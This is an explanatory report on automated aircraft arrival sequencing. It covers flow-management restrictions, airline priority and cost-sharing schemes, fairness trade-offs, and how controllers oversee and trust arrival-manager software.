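Neither model accounts for crews or the aircraft's next flight. Either might slow down an early arrival with few connecting passengers and so delay three flights that the same aircraft has to make later that day. For an airline with tight turnarounds, these later delays could cancel much of the gain.

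The later model also ran in a live trial in October 2022, alongside real traffic but without controlling it. It proposed new times for 11 of the 27 KLM flights it could have moved. For 17 flights checked afterwards, the predicted time of reaching the start of the approach was wrong by 2.7 minutes on average and by up to five minutes. The required gap between aircraft was 2.3 minutes, so the predictions could not reliably show which of two neighbouring flights would be first. Hoogendoorn concluded that the predictions were too poor for a trial in real operations.

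### Restrictions that trigger more restrictions

Delay also spreads through flow management, before aircraft reach the landing queue. IATA's *Delays caused by European ANSPs cost EUR 17.5 billion* (2026) estimates that flow delays attributed to Europe's air traffic providers cost EUR 17.5 billion from 2015 to 2025. IATA represents airlines, which have an interest in a high figure, and its total includes costs to passengers that the Westminster estimates leave out.

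When too many flights are due in one block of airspace, a European flow manager can restrict it by setting a place, a time window, the flights affected and a maximum number of entries per hour. Software then delays the take-off of enough flights to keep to the limit. Suppose 50 flights are due in a block near Munich that can take 40 in an hour. Ten of them leave later and miss the peak, but they also reach Vienna's airspace later. If that airspace is already full, Vienna needs its own restriction, which changes the traffic somewhere else.

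*Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "regulation cascading" and points to a problem in how Europe's software handles overlapping restrictions. If one restriction would delay a flight by 10 minutes and another by 25, the flight gets the longer delay. It then reaches the airspace covered by the 10-minute restriction 15 minutes later than it would have under that restriction alone, so the forecast behind that restriction is wrong.

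The researchers, from EUROCONTROL and the French civil aviation university ENAC, simulated seven busy days from the summer of 2023, each with more than 22,000 flights. A simple policy of capping every overloaded block at its stated capacity, starting with the worst, increased the network's overload on all seven days. On 5 August it delayed 2,904 flights by a total of 837,084 minutes, nearly five hours each. No flow manager would accept such a plan, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how much cascading happens in practice.

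The paper's own method adds restrictions one at a time and updates the traffic forecast after each. On the same day, it delayed 232 flights by a total of 8,567 minutes and reduced the overload. It takes at least two hours to compute, so it suits advance planning. It adds about twice as much delay per excess flight removed as a method that adjusts flights individually, but it removes far more of the overload.

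These restrictions affect which flights reach the arrival manager late, and so how much slack their passengers and aircraft have left.

### Who has the information

The airline knows who is connecting to which flight, how long each crew can still work and where each aircraft goes next. It also has a good estimate of when its own flights will arrive, calculated by the computer on board. The air traffic provider knows about other airlines' flights and decides the landing order. According to both theses, providers often have little insight into airlines' priorities.

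Airlines have commercial reasons not to share connection data, which show which routes feed which and how many people pay to use them. KLM withheld its figures even from a researcher whose work it was supporting. The data also go out of date quickly, since every rebooking or late departure changes someone's spare time between flights. An airline could instead give the provider only a ranking of its flights.

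It is unclear whether any arrival manager in service receives connection or crew data. Neither the FAA's description of TBFM nor the European guidelines cited earlier shows that these data are an input. Airlines have instead used software on their own side. Vervaat describes a commercial product from ATH Group that adjusts the arrival times of an airline's flights in coordination with air traffic control. A study of US Airways flights into Charlotte found that the product cut the time aircraft spent in the arrival area by about 5%, although only 6.5% of all arrivals followed its instructions. The arrival manager still set the order of the aircraft once they reached the arrival area.

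Hoogendoorn suggests that airlines share their more accurate arrival estimates in exchange for estimates for other carriers' flights. This would help with the prediction errors that made the live trial impractical, and no airline would have to reveal its passengers' bookings.

### Holding the departure instead

An airline can also save a connection by holding the onward flight, which does not require a better place in the landing order. The decision is mostly the airline's own, although a held flight may lose the take-off time that flow managers gave it. In 2019, United Airlines introduced ConnectionSaver, a tool that identifies departures it can hold for connecting passengers. Other airline software has different uses. Alaska Airlines' Flyways suggests routes to the dispatchers who plan the airline's flights, according to Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*.

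Suppose 12 passengers will miss an A320's departure by eight minutes, and each missed connection would cost €450. Holding the flight for them would save €5,400. Cook and Tanner put the average cost of a delay at the gate at €80 for five minutes and €500 for fifteen, so in an average case the hold would cost far less than it saves. But if 30 people already on board have only five minutes of slack for their own connections, the hold would cause 30 missed connections to prevent 12.

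The decisions to hold a connecting flight and to land an aircraft early affect each other. Once the airline has agreed to hold the Boston flight for eight minutes, its connecting passengers have eight more minutes to reach it, and landing their aircraft early may no longer have any benefit. A sequencing model that still had the old departure time would keep moving that aircraft up the queue and making others wait.

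## Weighing the criteria and sharing delay between airlines

A model that counts seconds of delay, kilograms of fuel and missed connections still needs a rule for choosing between them, because they often lead to different landing orders. The following example shows this with two aircraft. It uses the wake gaps from earlier, and all the other figures are made up.

Heavy jet A carries 300 passengers and burns 100 kg of fuel a minute. Large jet B carries 70 passengers and burns 35 kg a minute, and 12 of its passengers will miss a connection if it waits more than two minutes. Both aircraft could land now. If A lands first, B must wait 157 seconds because of A's wake. If B lands first, A must wait 60 seconds.

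| What the model counts | A first | B first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay | 157 seconds | 60 seconds | B first |
| Extra fuel | 92 kg | 100 kg | A first |
| Passenger delay | 183 passenger-minutes | 300 passenger-minutes | A first |
| Missed connections | 12 | 0 | B first |

First-come, first-served order gives no answer, since the two are tied. Which aircraft waits depends on what the designer decided to count.

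Small changes to the figures can change some of these results. If A burned 90 kg a minute, landing B first would save fuel as well. If B's passengers had three minutes to spare, nobody would miss a connection in either order. The results also depend on the next aircraft in the queue. A heavy jet behind these two would land 61 seconds sooner if B went first, but a large jet would land only 9 seconds sooner, because it would then be directly behind A and would itself need the 157-second gap.

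### Combining the criteria

Several of the models described earlier use a weighted sum, which multiplies each criterion by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a designer counts only aircraft delay and passenger delay:

score = w × minutes of aircraft delay + passenger-minutes of delay

Landing A first scores 2.62w + 183, and landing B first scores w + 300. The system picks the order with the lower score, so B lands first if w is more than about 72. With w = 70, landing A first scores 366 and landing B first scores 370, so A lands first. With w = 75, the scores are 379 and 375, so B lands first.

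A weighted sum produces a single order quickly and treats the same situation the same way every time. The drawback is that its weights contain a judgement about whose time matters, and few people outside the design team will ever see them. Leaving out a criterion is also a judgement, because it gives that criterion a weight of zero. Vervaat assumed a cost of €139 per missed connection, so if B's 12 passengers missed theirs, the cost would be €1,668. Passenger delay would have to cost more than €14 a minute for each person to outweigh that, so a model that counted connections would almost certainly land B first. A model without connection data might land A first, even though nobody had decided that connections don't matter.

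Weighted sums can also rule out an even split of delay. Suppose one landing order delays airline X by ten minutes and airline Y by none, another does the reverse, and a third delays each by six. Whatever the weights, one of the uneven orders has a lower weighted total than the third, so the third is never chosen. A designer who wants airlines to share delay has to add a separate requirement, such as a limit on the delay any one airline can receive.

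A strict ranking of the criteria needs no weights. The model compares landing orders on the most important criterion and moves to the next one only if they tie. This is easy to explain, and anyone can check whether the software followed it. But a tiny difference on a higher-ranked criterion overrides a huge one on a lower-ranked criterion. If fuel ranks highest, A lands first to save 8 kg, even though 12 people miss their connections.

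Designers can soften this by treating close values as ties, but then the comparison can go round in a circle. Suppose fuel differences below 20 kg count as a tie, which missed connections then settle:

| Landing order | Extra fuel | Missed connections |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 kg | 0 |
| Q | 85 kg | 5 |
| R | 70 kg | 10 |

P beats Q and Q beats R on connections, but R beats P on fuel. The winner therefore depends on which pair the software compares first.

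A controller can also make the final choice. The model discards a landing order if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Researchers call the remaining orders the Pareto set. In the two-aircraft example, both orders remain, so a controller would weigh 8 kg of fuel against 12 missed connections. *A Hybrid Tabu/Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (Soykan, 2016) presents a program of this kind and tests it on data from Washington Dulles. The program looks for schedules with the best compromises between using the runway fully and treating aircraft fairly, and Soykan suggests including it in controllers' tools.

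This makes the value judgement explicit, but a controller has only seconds to decide, and with 20 aircraft the set may contain far more landing orders than anyone could compare. Two controllers might also choose differently in the same situation, which airlines would find hard to accept.

Comparing compromises is more practical before a system goes into use. In *Scheduling models for optimal aircraft traffic control at busy airports*, Samà, D'Ariano and colleagues (2017) solved realistic traffic problems with different objectives and identified the solutions that did reasonably well on all their measures. *A decision making framework for incorporating fairness* has airlines and other interested parties vote on the compromise they prefer. It deals with airport slots, which airlines obtain well in advance and which permit them to use a busy airport at set times.

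An air traffic provider could set the weights for landing orders in a similar way. It could run past traffic through the model, show airlines how each set of weights would have affected their flights, and put the agreed weights into the live system. People would then debate the trade-off in advance, and the software would still produce one order in seconds.

### Who sets the weights

Current systems may have few weights to set. *Flight Arrival Scheduling Models for Incorporating Collaborative Decision-Making Concepts* (Hao, 2021) states that existing time-based systems neither distinguish between aircraft by the cost of delay nor take airlines' preferences into account. *A Scheduling Algorithm Compatible with a Distributed Management of Arrivals* (Sadovsky and Windhorst) states that airlines have few ways, if any, to influence the times that the US arrival manager, TBFM, assigns to their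 flights. Even a first-come, first-served rule involves a value judgement, since it treats an aircraft carrying 300 people the same as one carrying 70, but the rule is simple and everyone can see it.

Researchers usually pick the weights in their models themselves or take costs from an airline. *Egalitarian and Congestion Aware Truthful Airport Slot Allocation Mechanism* (2021) lets a policymaker set some of the weights. The policymaker can give extra weight to flights serving remote cities, based on the cities' population and a measure of social progress.

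It is unclear whether any air traffic provider publishes the weights its arrival manager uses. If one did, an airline could check whether its aircraft had lost a place in the landing order because of the rules, but it would also learn which figures were worth exaggerating. The risk of exaggeration is small for facts the provider can verify, such as the type of aircraft, and larger for passenger connections, which only the airline knows about.

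Engineers can calculate how each weight affects the queue, but they can't determine by engineering alone how many minutes of other people's time a missed connection is worth. The airlines that know most about this have a stake in the answer because they all have flights in the queue. That is a good reason for a public regulator to approve the weights, whoever proposes them.

### Rival ideas of a fair order

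Researchers and airlines have no agreed definition of fairness (Gasparin, Castelli and colleagues, 2025, *A User-Driven Prioritisation Process implementation and optimisation for ATFM hotspot resolution*).

Keeping the original order applies one rule to every flight, and no airline can gain a place by claiming to need it more. Equal delays can do very unequal harm, but supporters can reply that the order is predictable and that nobody has to judge whose flight matters most. The case for keeping the order is stronger in flow management than at the runway. Flow managers hand out slots of equal length, and Gasparin and colleagues note that assigning them in the planned order already minimises total delay. Any other order could only move delay from one flight to another. At the runway, the gaps depend on which aircraft is in front, so reordering can reduce the total delay.

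Makhtoumi (2020), in *Fairness in Slot Allocation*, objects to equal slots because aircraft need different amounts of room. In a made-up example with 14 flights at Istanbul, slots sized to the aircraft cut total delay from 329 minutes to 160. Most of that saving arises because the equal slots last five minutes each, while the sized ones average just over three.

A limit on position shifts keeps each flight from falling far back in the landing order, but losing one place can cause very different delays, such as 60 seconds for A and 157 for B. A limit in seconds would solve that, but the model could still delay the same airline's flights every day. *Revisit the fairness issues in flight landing scheduling* proposes definitions of fairness that also account for how each airline has fared in the past.

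Another approach is to minimise the largest delay, which protects whichever aircraft would otherwise wait longest. In the two-aircraft example, this puts B first. This approach ignores the other delays, so if one aircraft has to wait ten minutes in any order, a schedule that delays all the others by nine minutes scores the same as one that delays them by one minute. Minimising the second-largest delay next, then the third, and so on, solves this, but it can add a lot to the total delay to save the worst-placed flight a few seconds.

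Airlines might prefer that each company have the same average delay per flight. Suppose a hub airline has 20 flights in a day, ten of them in the morning peak, and a rival has five, all in the peak. All of the day's 100 minutes of delay occur in the peak. An equal average would be four minutes per flight, so the rival's flights would wait four minutes each. The hub airline's ten peak flights would have to take the other 80 minutes, or eight minutes each, in the same queue. Comparing only peak flights removes this distortion. Averages for small airlines would still vary a lot from day to day, so a provider would need to compare them over months.

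The remaining idea is to choose the order with the lowest total cost, regardless of which airlines bear it. Gasparin and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using an example of 15 flights from three airlines at a place that has lost half its capacity. The cheapest plan puts airline C's flights last because they cost the least to delay, so airlines A and B gain at C's expense.

One reply is to add a rule that no airline may have higher costs than it would in the original order. Airlines regard this as a basic condition of fairness, according to research that Gasparin and colleagues cite. In their example, the rule protects C from loss, but C gains nothing because the plan still gives the improvements to the flights that are expensive to delay.

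Weighting delay by passenger numbers often sends small aircraft to the back, and airlines that fly them could make a similar complaint about it. But the smaller aircraft sometimes goes first. A lands ahead of B because 70 people waiting 157 seconds adds up to fewer passenger-minutes than 300 people waiting 60 seconds. If B had 115 passengers or more, it would go first, although A would still have more than twice as many, because the wake gaps make A wait less time behind B than B would wait behind A.

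However, a 40-seat turboprop would nearly always have to wait for a full wide-body, and it may be a remote town's only flight that day. A designer can limit the harm by capping how long any aircraft may wait or by giving such flights extra weight. Counting each aircraft equally would avoid the problem, but each of A's passengers would then count for less than a quarter as much as each of B's.

Chin et al. (2020) found in computer experiments on drone traffic that plans could be made much fairer with little loss of efficiency. Drones don't queue for one runway with long wake gaps, so the result may not carry over to arrivals. *Arrival trade-offs considering total flight and passenger delays and fairness*, by Montlaur and Delgado, examines the same trade-off at airports with reduced capacity. It measures unfairness by how far a plan departs from ration by schedule, the rule that US flow managers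 use.

### Letting airlines rank their own flights

A provider can avoid judging what each flight is worth by giving every airline a share of the capacity and letting the airline decide which of its flights benefit. Flow managers already do this in the hours before departure.

US ground delay programmes assign the reduced number of arrival slots in the order of the original timetable, a rule called ration by schedule. An older method used the latest arrival estimates, so an airline that reported a late flight could receive a later slot and even more delay. Under ration by schedule, an airline that reports a late flight keeps the slot and can use it for another of its flights.

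A step called compression then fills the gaps left by cancellations. In Makhtoumi's Istanbul example, Pegasus cancels the third flight in the queue. It moves its flight in fourth place into the empty slot, its flight in ninth place into the fourth slot, and its flight in eleventh place into the ninth. Pegasus has no later flight to put in the eleventh slot, so Turkish Airlines' flights move up. Fearing and Barnhart describe compression as a series of one-to-one exchanges that reward the airline that cancelled. Without that reward, an airline might not report a cancellation, leaving the slot unused.

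Europe's flow managers allocate slots on a "first planned, first served" basis. Decades of research on better allocations have not replaced this rule because, as Hoang and Delahaye (2025) explain in *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality*, people in the system value a stable plan more than a perfect one. Flight plans and weather forecasts change constantly, and recalculating the best plan every 15 minutes would produce a stream of new take-off times for airlines, towers and flow managers to process.

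The User-Driven Prioritisation Process (UDPP), which Europe's air traffic research programme developed with airlines, adds some choice to that rule. An airline sees its slots and can rearrange its flights until a cut-off time. Pilon, Guichard and Cliff describe three tools for this in *Reducing Impact of Delays using Airspace User-Driven Flight Prioritisation*.

With fleet delay reordering, an airline ranks its flights, and the software redistributes them among the airline's own slots. Suppose its slots are at 10:00, 10:20 and 10:40, and the flight at 10:40 has the most connecting passengers. If the airline ranks that flight first, the flight moves to 10:00 and the other two move back. The software won't give any flight a slot earlier than its original time.

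Selective flight protection can put a flight back on time even when its airline has no slot at that time. Suppose an airline has one flight in the 10:00 slot and another, due at 10:20, that the restriction has delayed to 11:00. The airline can move the first flight to 11:00 and the second to 10:20. Other airlines' flights between 10:00 and 10:20 each move up one place, which frees the 10:20 slot.

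With margins, the airline sets a deadline for a flight, such as the moment when its first passengers would miss their connections, and doesn't have to give a reason.

In 2019, Pilon and colleagues reported on 51 simulation runs in which experts from six airlines used these tools for arrivals at Paris Charles de Gaulle. On average, the airlines recovered 58% of the extra costs from the delays, with results ranging from 3% to 124%. A figure above 100% means that the airline also reduced costs it had before the disruption. Among flights whose airlines did not take part, 7.8% had less delay and none had more. Successful connections rose by only 2.1%, partly because some airlines concentrated on landing before a night curfew.

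The real savings would probably be smaller. The test covered one day's traffic at one airport, and its cost model was based on expert judgement and left out crew duty limits. The participants also could not use some of their normal options, such as swapping aircraft, so they had fewer alternatives to the new tools than they would in practice. Airlines with six flights or fewer in the restriction had much less chance to use the tools, and an airline with one flight has no other flight to swap it with.

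Gasparin and colleagues report that some airports already use versions of UDPP, mostly with manual or partly automated procedures. The ATM Master Plan has an undated entry for slot swaps between airlines in the same alliance, with a note that full deployment of the wider idea was not planned at that stage. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Giving airspace users a say in arrivals planning* describes an extension in which airlines recommend a priority order for flights affected by arrival restrictions. The airlines' recommendation goes to Europe's network manager, which runs flow management, while the arrival manager and controllers still decide the landing order.

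NASA has studied airline priorities closer to the runway. In *Airline arrival prioritization in sequencing and scheduling*, Carr, Erzberger and Neuman describe a method that schedules a hub airline's wave of arrivals, called a bank, in the airline's preferred order instead of by estimated time of arrival. In simulation, this often brought the landing order closer to the one the airline wanted, with little or no extra delay. The method doesn't help an airline with only one flight in the rush, because that airline has no order to prefer.

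A later NASA design gives airlines more control, which can have drawbacks. In *A Simulation Study of Bin-and-Sort Policies in a Distributed System*, Sadovsky, Windhorst and colleagues split 54 flights to Newark between two private scheduling services, 31 to one and 23 to the other. Each service ranked its own flights without seeing the other's. A central computer kept a record of free times and let the services schedule their top-ranked flights first, then their second-ranked flights, and so on. When both services requested the same time for flights of equal rank, the central computer decided which went first, using a rule such as the earliest expected landing.

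| Average per flight | Two services (15 runs) | One central scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before take-off, all flights | 8.2–10.8 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Delay before take-off, larger fleet | 11.4–14.6 minutes | – |
| Delay before take-off, smaller fleet | 3.4–6.0 minutes | – |
| Delay in the air, all flights | 0.2–0.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

Average delay before take-off roughly doubled, and some flights left about an hour late, compared with at most about ten minutes under the central scheduler. A small part of this increase replaced delay in the air. Sadovsky and colleagues attribute the difference to each service lacking information about the other's flights.

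The larger fleet did worse because the services took turns scheduling flights. After 23 rounds, the smaller fleet had scheduled all its flights, and the larger fleet's last eight flights had to take whatever times were left. Giving the larger fleet more turns would correct this, but Sadovsky and colleagues warn that it might help big airlines grow further and lead to monopolies.

The services ranked their flights at random because real airlines' priorities are confidential. The experiment could therefore measure the extra delay, but not how much an airline would gain from having its most important flights scheduled first. Ten minutes of delay to flights that can absorb it might be worth accepting to protect a few time-critical flights.

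### Why airlines might exaggerate

A more direct method is to ask every airline what delay would cost each flight and minimise the total. Soomer and Franx (2005) designed such a system in *Scheduling aircraft landing using airlines' preferences*. In an example with 14 flights in low visibility, two airlines cared about connections and a third about punctuality. Compared with first-come, first-served order, the system cut missed connections at the first two airlines from 20 to 9 and delay at the third from 50 minutes to none. Two flights waited about 40 minutes, but only one of their passengers missed a connection.

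An airline can get better places by overstating its costs. If B's airline claims that every missed connection costs €5,000, the provider has no easy way to check. Once one airline does this, honest airlines lose places until they do it too, and the figures no longer reflect real costs.

Soomer and Franx deal with this by rescaling each airline's figures to the same average:

scaled cost = stated cost × (common average ÷ this airline's average)

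An airline that multiplies all its costs by ten also multiplies its average by ten, so it gains nothing. The scaling preserves the ratios between an airline's flights, so if the airline says one flight is three times as costly to delay as another, that ratio stays the same in the model.

A loophole remains for airlines that fly at both busy and quiet times. Suppose the common average is 10 and an airline has half its flights in the peak. It can state a cost of 1 for its quiet-time flights, which face little delay anyway, and 19 for those in the peak. A rival with all its flights in the peak has to average 10 there, which puts it at a disadvantage. Soomer and Franx suggest calculating a separate scale for each period. Scaling also prevents an airline with a single flight from indicating that today's flight matters more than yesterday's, though the airline can still indicate when the costs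 of delay start to climb.

Soomer and Franx tested the method on 4,135 arrivals from one week in 2004 at a major European hub, assuming low visibility throughout. Compared with first-come, first-served, costs at the ten largest airlines fell by an average of 47%, with reductions ranging from 1% to 82%. The researchers drew most of the costs at random from plausible ranges, treated the timetable as an exact forecast, and let flights from within Europe wait up to three hours, mostly on the ground. A scaled system can therefore benefit every large airline, but the savings would be different in normal weather.

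An airline gains nothing by exaggerating urgency when it can only rearrange its own flights. If it ranks them all as urgent, the software has no basis for choosing between them, and if it ranks the wrong one first, the airline harms itself. This is a major advantage of fleet delay reordering, but the method cannot make trades between airlines. If A and B belong to different airlines and A is ahead, B's 12 passengers miss their connections, even if A's airline would hardly mind waiting a minute.

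Payments could make such trades possible. *Egalitarian and Congestion Aware Truthful Airport Slot Allocation Mechanism* proposes charging each flight for the loss its presence causes to others. Suppose A's airline states that waiting would cost it €150, and B's states €1,800. B goes first and pays €150. If B's airline had claimed €18,000, it would have paid the same €150, so exaggerating would not have helped. If waiting would really have cost it only €100, exaggerating could have won it first place, but it would have paid €150 to save €100. An airline acting alone therefore does best by stating its true cost.

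Airlines and providers may not want landing times traded for real money, so some researchers use credits instead. Hoang and colleagues mention one such market that reorders flow-management slots while keeping airlines' preferences private. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, in which airlines spend credits to keep slots when an airport loses capacity. If capacity falls from 40 landings an hour to 30, an airline with ten slots is entitled to 7.5. At a price of 20 credits per slot, it can take eight slots and pay 10 credits, or take seven and receive 10. Its balance carries over to the next period, so an airline that claims an urgent need every time will run out of credits.

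Credits reduce exaggeration but cannot eliminate it. Kim and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can in general guarantee all of the following:

- No other allocation would make one airline better off without making another worse off.
- Every airline does best by telling the truth.
- No airline loses by taking part.
- The scheme never creates new credits, which would devalue the savings of airlines that did not trade.

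Their own design keeps the last two and gives up some of the others. It can divide airlines into groups, find a price in each, and charge everyone the lowest one. An airline gains from misreporting only if its bid changes that common price, and the probability of this limits its expected gain. But airlines can then trade only within their own group, so some useful exchanges never happen. In simulations, the scheme reduced the modelled costs of delays and cancellations compared with an ordinary ground delay programme.

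Credits are also worth little to an airline that seldom uses the airport, because it has few chances to spend them.

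## The controller's part in an automated sequence

The model outputs a list of landing times, and controllers still have to guide the aircraft to meet them. The arrival manager displays the list as a vertical timeline, with each flight's callsign at its scheduled time of arrival (STA) and, beside it, the delay advice (the time the flight should lose or gain).

*Human-Centred Design in Air Traffic Control Systems* (Rossi, 2024), a University of Bologna thesis written at the Italian provider ENAV, explains how that advice reaches individual controllers. An arriving flight crosses several blocks of airspace, called sectors, each with its own controller. The software assigns the outermost sector as much of the delay as it can absorb, then moves inward. If a flight must land ten minutes later and its three sectors can absorb three, five and ten minutes, their controllers see three, five and two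 minutes. Each controller tries to bring the number to zero before handing the flight on. If the sectors together cannot absorb the whole delay, the software advises holding.

Rossi's simulator, built to imitate the real system, rounds the advice to whole minutes because controllers can't steer an aircraft to the second. A minute is most of the 69-second gap between two mid-sized jets, so rounding up can waste nearly a whole landing slot.

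### Changing the order

In *Evaluation of an Arrival Coordinator Position in a Terminal Metering Environment*, Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues describe the controls in a NASA research version of the US arrival manager. A coordinator could drag a flight to a new time, swap two flights, change a flight's runway, or suspend a flight so that the scheduler ignored it. The coordinator could also use "reschedule only" to find another slot for one aircraft, or "reschedule and after" to recalculate the times for that aircraft and every aircraft behind it.

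The coordinator's choice of command affects both spacing and delays. In the first section's example, B lands at 11:01:09 and C at 11:02:18. If the coordinator drags B back by 30 seconds, to 11:01:39, and changes nothing else, C is only 39 seconds behind it, which is too close. Rescheduling B and everything after it moves C to 11:02:48 and leaves D at 11:05:00. Swapping B and C instead cuts C's delay from 78 seconds to 9 and raises B's from 49 to 118. The total stays at 127 seconds because the required gaps are all the same.

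In the NASA version, every change took effect immediately. Controllers' radar screens had markers showing where each aircraft should be, and these jumped to new positions. The coordinator asked for a "what-if" function so that he could try a change before everyone else saw it.

A controller can also override the order without editing the timeline, by turning one aircraft in ahead of another. In the system Rossi describes, the software detects the change at its next update and recalculates the delay advice. It no longer changes the order inside the frozen zone, so a supervisor would have to enter the swap by hand.

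### Who answers for separation and who for the order

The controller talking to the pilots is responsible for keeping aircraft separated, which takes priority over the schedule. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) write in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* that the most advanced UK tools predict conflicts but don't suggest instructions, and that responsibility rests entirely with the controller.

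The supervisor or coordinator is responsible for the landing order. At Phoenix, the terminal facility's staff are expected to comply fully with the arrival coordinator's directions. A controller there can refuse an instruction that would bring two aircraft too close, but has much less freedom to refuse one that only seems inefficient. The provider is responsible for the software itself, through the approval process that comes before its use.

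### How often people change the plan

It is unclear how often controllers follow the proposed order in daily work. Comparing the timeline with the landings can overstate this, because software that adapts to controllers' actions eventually updates the timeline to match them. A fair comparison would use the proposed order saved at the moment it froze and the order in which the aircraft landed.

Kupfer and colleagues counted only the changes that one coordinator made to the schedule. In September 2013 they simulated arrivals at Phoenix with recently retired controllers, who had 26 years' experience on average. The coordinator had worked in that role at Phoenix for nine years. The count covers eight one-hour runs with heavy traffic, with about 64 flights entering the terminal area in each run.

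| Change | Four runs landing eastward | Four runs landing westward |
|---|---|---|
| Flight dragged to a new time | 8 | 50 |
| One flight rescheduled | 4 | 25 |
| "Reschedule and after" | 0 | 2, which moved 15 other flights |
| Runway changed | 1 | 9 |
| Flight suspended | 0 | 20 |
| Two flights swapped | 0 | 2 |

The coordinator made 12 changes to frozen times in the eastward runs, or one for every 21 flights, and 92 in the westward runs, or one for every three. The westward traffic included small aircraft from nearby airports, and the scheduler did not have their routes. The coordinator suspended these aircraft, looked for gaps, and widened the gaps by moving the aircraft next to them. In one case he delayed a jet's landing time by 30 seconds to fit a small aircraft in front of it.

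Most of the controller's changes made room for flights that the model couldn't schedule, and few corrected its order. He gave the initial sequence the top score of seven as a starting point. The simulation probably exaggerated the need for changes, because its flights took off at fixed times, whereas a real coordinator can keep such flights on the ground until there is a gap. The results also come from only one person.

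The other controllers sometimes lost track of the plan. The software had sent a business jet arriving from the north to the southern runway, and the coordinator said that neither controller involved could see the whole picture unless he told them. One of them asked, "Who goes behind who?" The coordinator said the tools had greatly reduced his coordination with the team. This saves work when the order is obvious but may surprise controllers when it isn't.

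In a thesis, Rossi states that controllers make limited use of arrival managers because they don't readily accept them. Rossi observed this during time spent at ENAV and did not measure it, though it fits Hasevoets and Conroy's earlier finding. Rossi mainly blames the display, which showed the delay advice on a separate screen from the radar, so controllers had to look away from the traffic to read it.

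Rossi designed an alternative that put the advice in each aircraft's radar label, coloured by the size of the delay, and showed it to two Rome controllers with 29 and 34 years' experience. Both liked having the delay in the label and wanted an aircraft selected on the radar to light up on the timeline. When asked which flights would have landed ten minutes later, they gave different answers, one of which was wrong.

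They also described problems that a new screen wouldn't fix. One said that small delays are hard to manage while an aircraft is cruising at high speed, and that the software should leave those delays to the sectors near the airport. That conflicts with the fuel argument for slowing aircraft early, at least for small delays. The same controller said the person managing the sequence was overloaded because they usually coordinate the whole area as well. Two interviews can't establish how common these complaints are, but they make it doubtful that the display is the main cause.

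### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is giving a computer's advice too much weight. Complacency is checking the computer less than one should, typically while busy with something else. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on both and found them in experts as well as beginners.

They lead to two kinds of mistake. A controller may follow bad advice, such as a landing order that requires a jet to overtake a heavy aircraft on the same route, or may miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. The small aircraft at Phoenix show how the second mistake could happen. Once the coordinator had suspended them, they no longer appeared on the timeline of scheduled landings, so anyone who treated that timeline as a complete list would have forgotten them.

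The risk should grow as the controller has less to do. In the simulator used for *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*, an arrival manager calculated commands such as "descend" and "reduce speed", and the simulated aircraft carried them out automatically. The controller could add commands but very rarely had a conflict to detect. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* reports brain recordings from 14 Italian professional controllers working at two levels of automation in a simulated terminal area. Such recordings may show that a controller's attention has dropped, but to find out whether that matters for the landing order, researchers would also have to plant faulty landing sequences and count how many the controllers caught.

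For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. They found that controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual situations a tool handles badly, and compare one tool with another when in doubt. Controllers are also trained never to rely on tools alone. The study doesn't measure how often they follow these good practices on a busy shift.

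Controllers may also ignore good advice, and they are more likely to do so when it keeps changing. Carvell and colleagues trained a software agent, by trial and error, to steer two simulated aircraft along their routes. With no penalty for issuing instructions, the agent kept the aircraft mostly near their routes but gave an average of 113 instructions in a half-hour run, often turning an aircraft left and then right again. No controller or pilot could have worked with this. Adding a penalty cut the average to 14.5, and merging repeated small turns into single instructions cut it to 7.2.

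The share of proposals that a supervisor accepts can't distinguish sound judgement from automation bias. Suppose three supervisors each review 1,000 proposed changes to the order, of which 50 are poor (the figures are made up):

| Supervisor | Good proposals accepted, of 950 | Poor proposals accepted, of 50 | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 902 | 48 | 95% |
| Y | 940 | 10 | 95% |
| Z | 550 | 5 | 56% |

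X and Y have the same acceptance rate, but X accepts poor proposals as readily as good ones. Z catches nearly all the poor ones but also rejects 400 good ones. To fill in such a table, a provider has to find out which proposals were poor, either by planting errors in a simulator or by replaying real traffic afterwards. The log should also record how long each proposal was on the screen before a controller accepted it, and how often the order had changed before a controller overrode it. Acceptance within a second or two suggests that the controller did not check the proposal, while overrides that cluster after repeated changes suggest that the software changes the order too often.

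### Testing the claim that a human decides

Providers and manufacturers often say that software only advises and a human decides. Whether that is true depends on the working conditions, which a provider can check.

The supervisor needs time to judge a proposed landing order. Rossi puts the capacity of Rome Fiumicino at about 45 arrivals an hour, or one every 80 seconds. In NASA's design, a flight can be reordered for about ten minutes, so at that rate seven or eight flights are open to reordering at any time. Eight flights can land in 40,320 orders. A supervisor can see whether the proposed order looks workable but cannot check that it is the best one. In practice the supervisor can only veto the order, and one with a second job may not have enough attention to spare even for that.

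A supervisor's veto is of little use without the reasons behind the proposal. A supervisor who sees only that B is ahead of A can't know whether this order saves 12 connections or results from a mistyped weight. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of showing the reasons, using experimental agents that control cruising aircraft. They highlighted the other aircraft that had influenced a decision, and for one agent they also drew its plans for all the aircraft concerned.

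The highlighting helped controllers find mistakes. In one case, an agent had treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, when the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The full plans were useful too, but one controller called them "a lot to interpret". For a landing order, a single line such as "B first saves 12 connections but burns 8 kg more fuel" might therefore work better than a display of every criterion.

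Seeing the reasons didn't make the controllers trust the agents. They often judged the decisions below professional standard, and one described growing more negative each time an agent failed to act early. Explanations ought to work this way, since they are meant to let people reject bad advice. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part.

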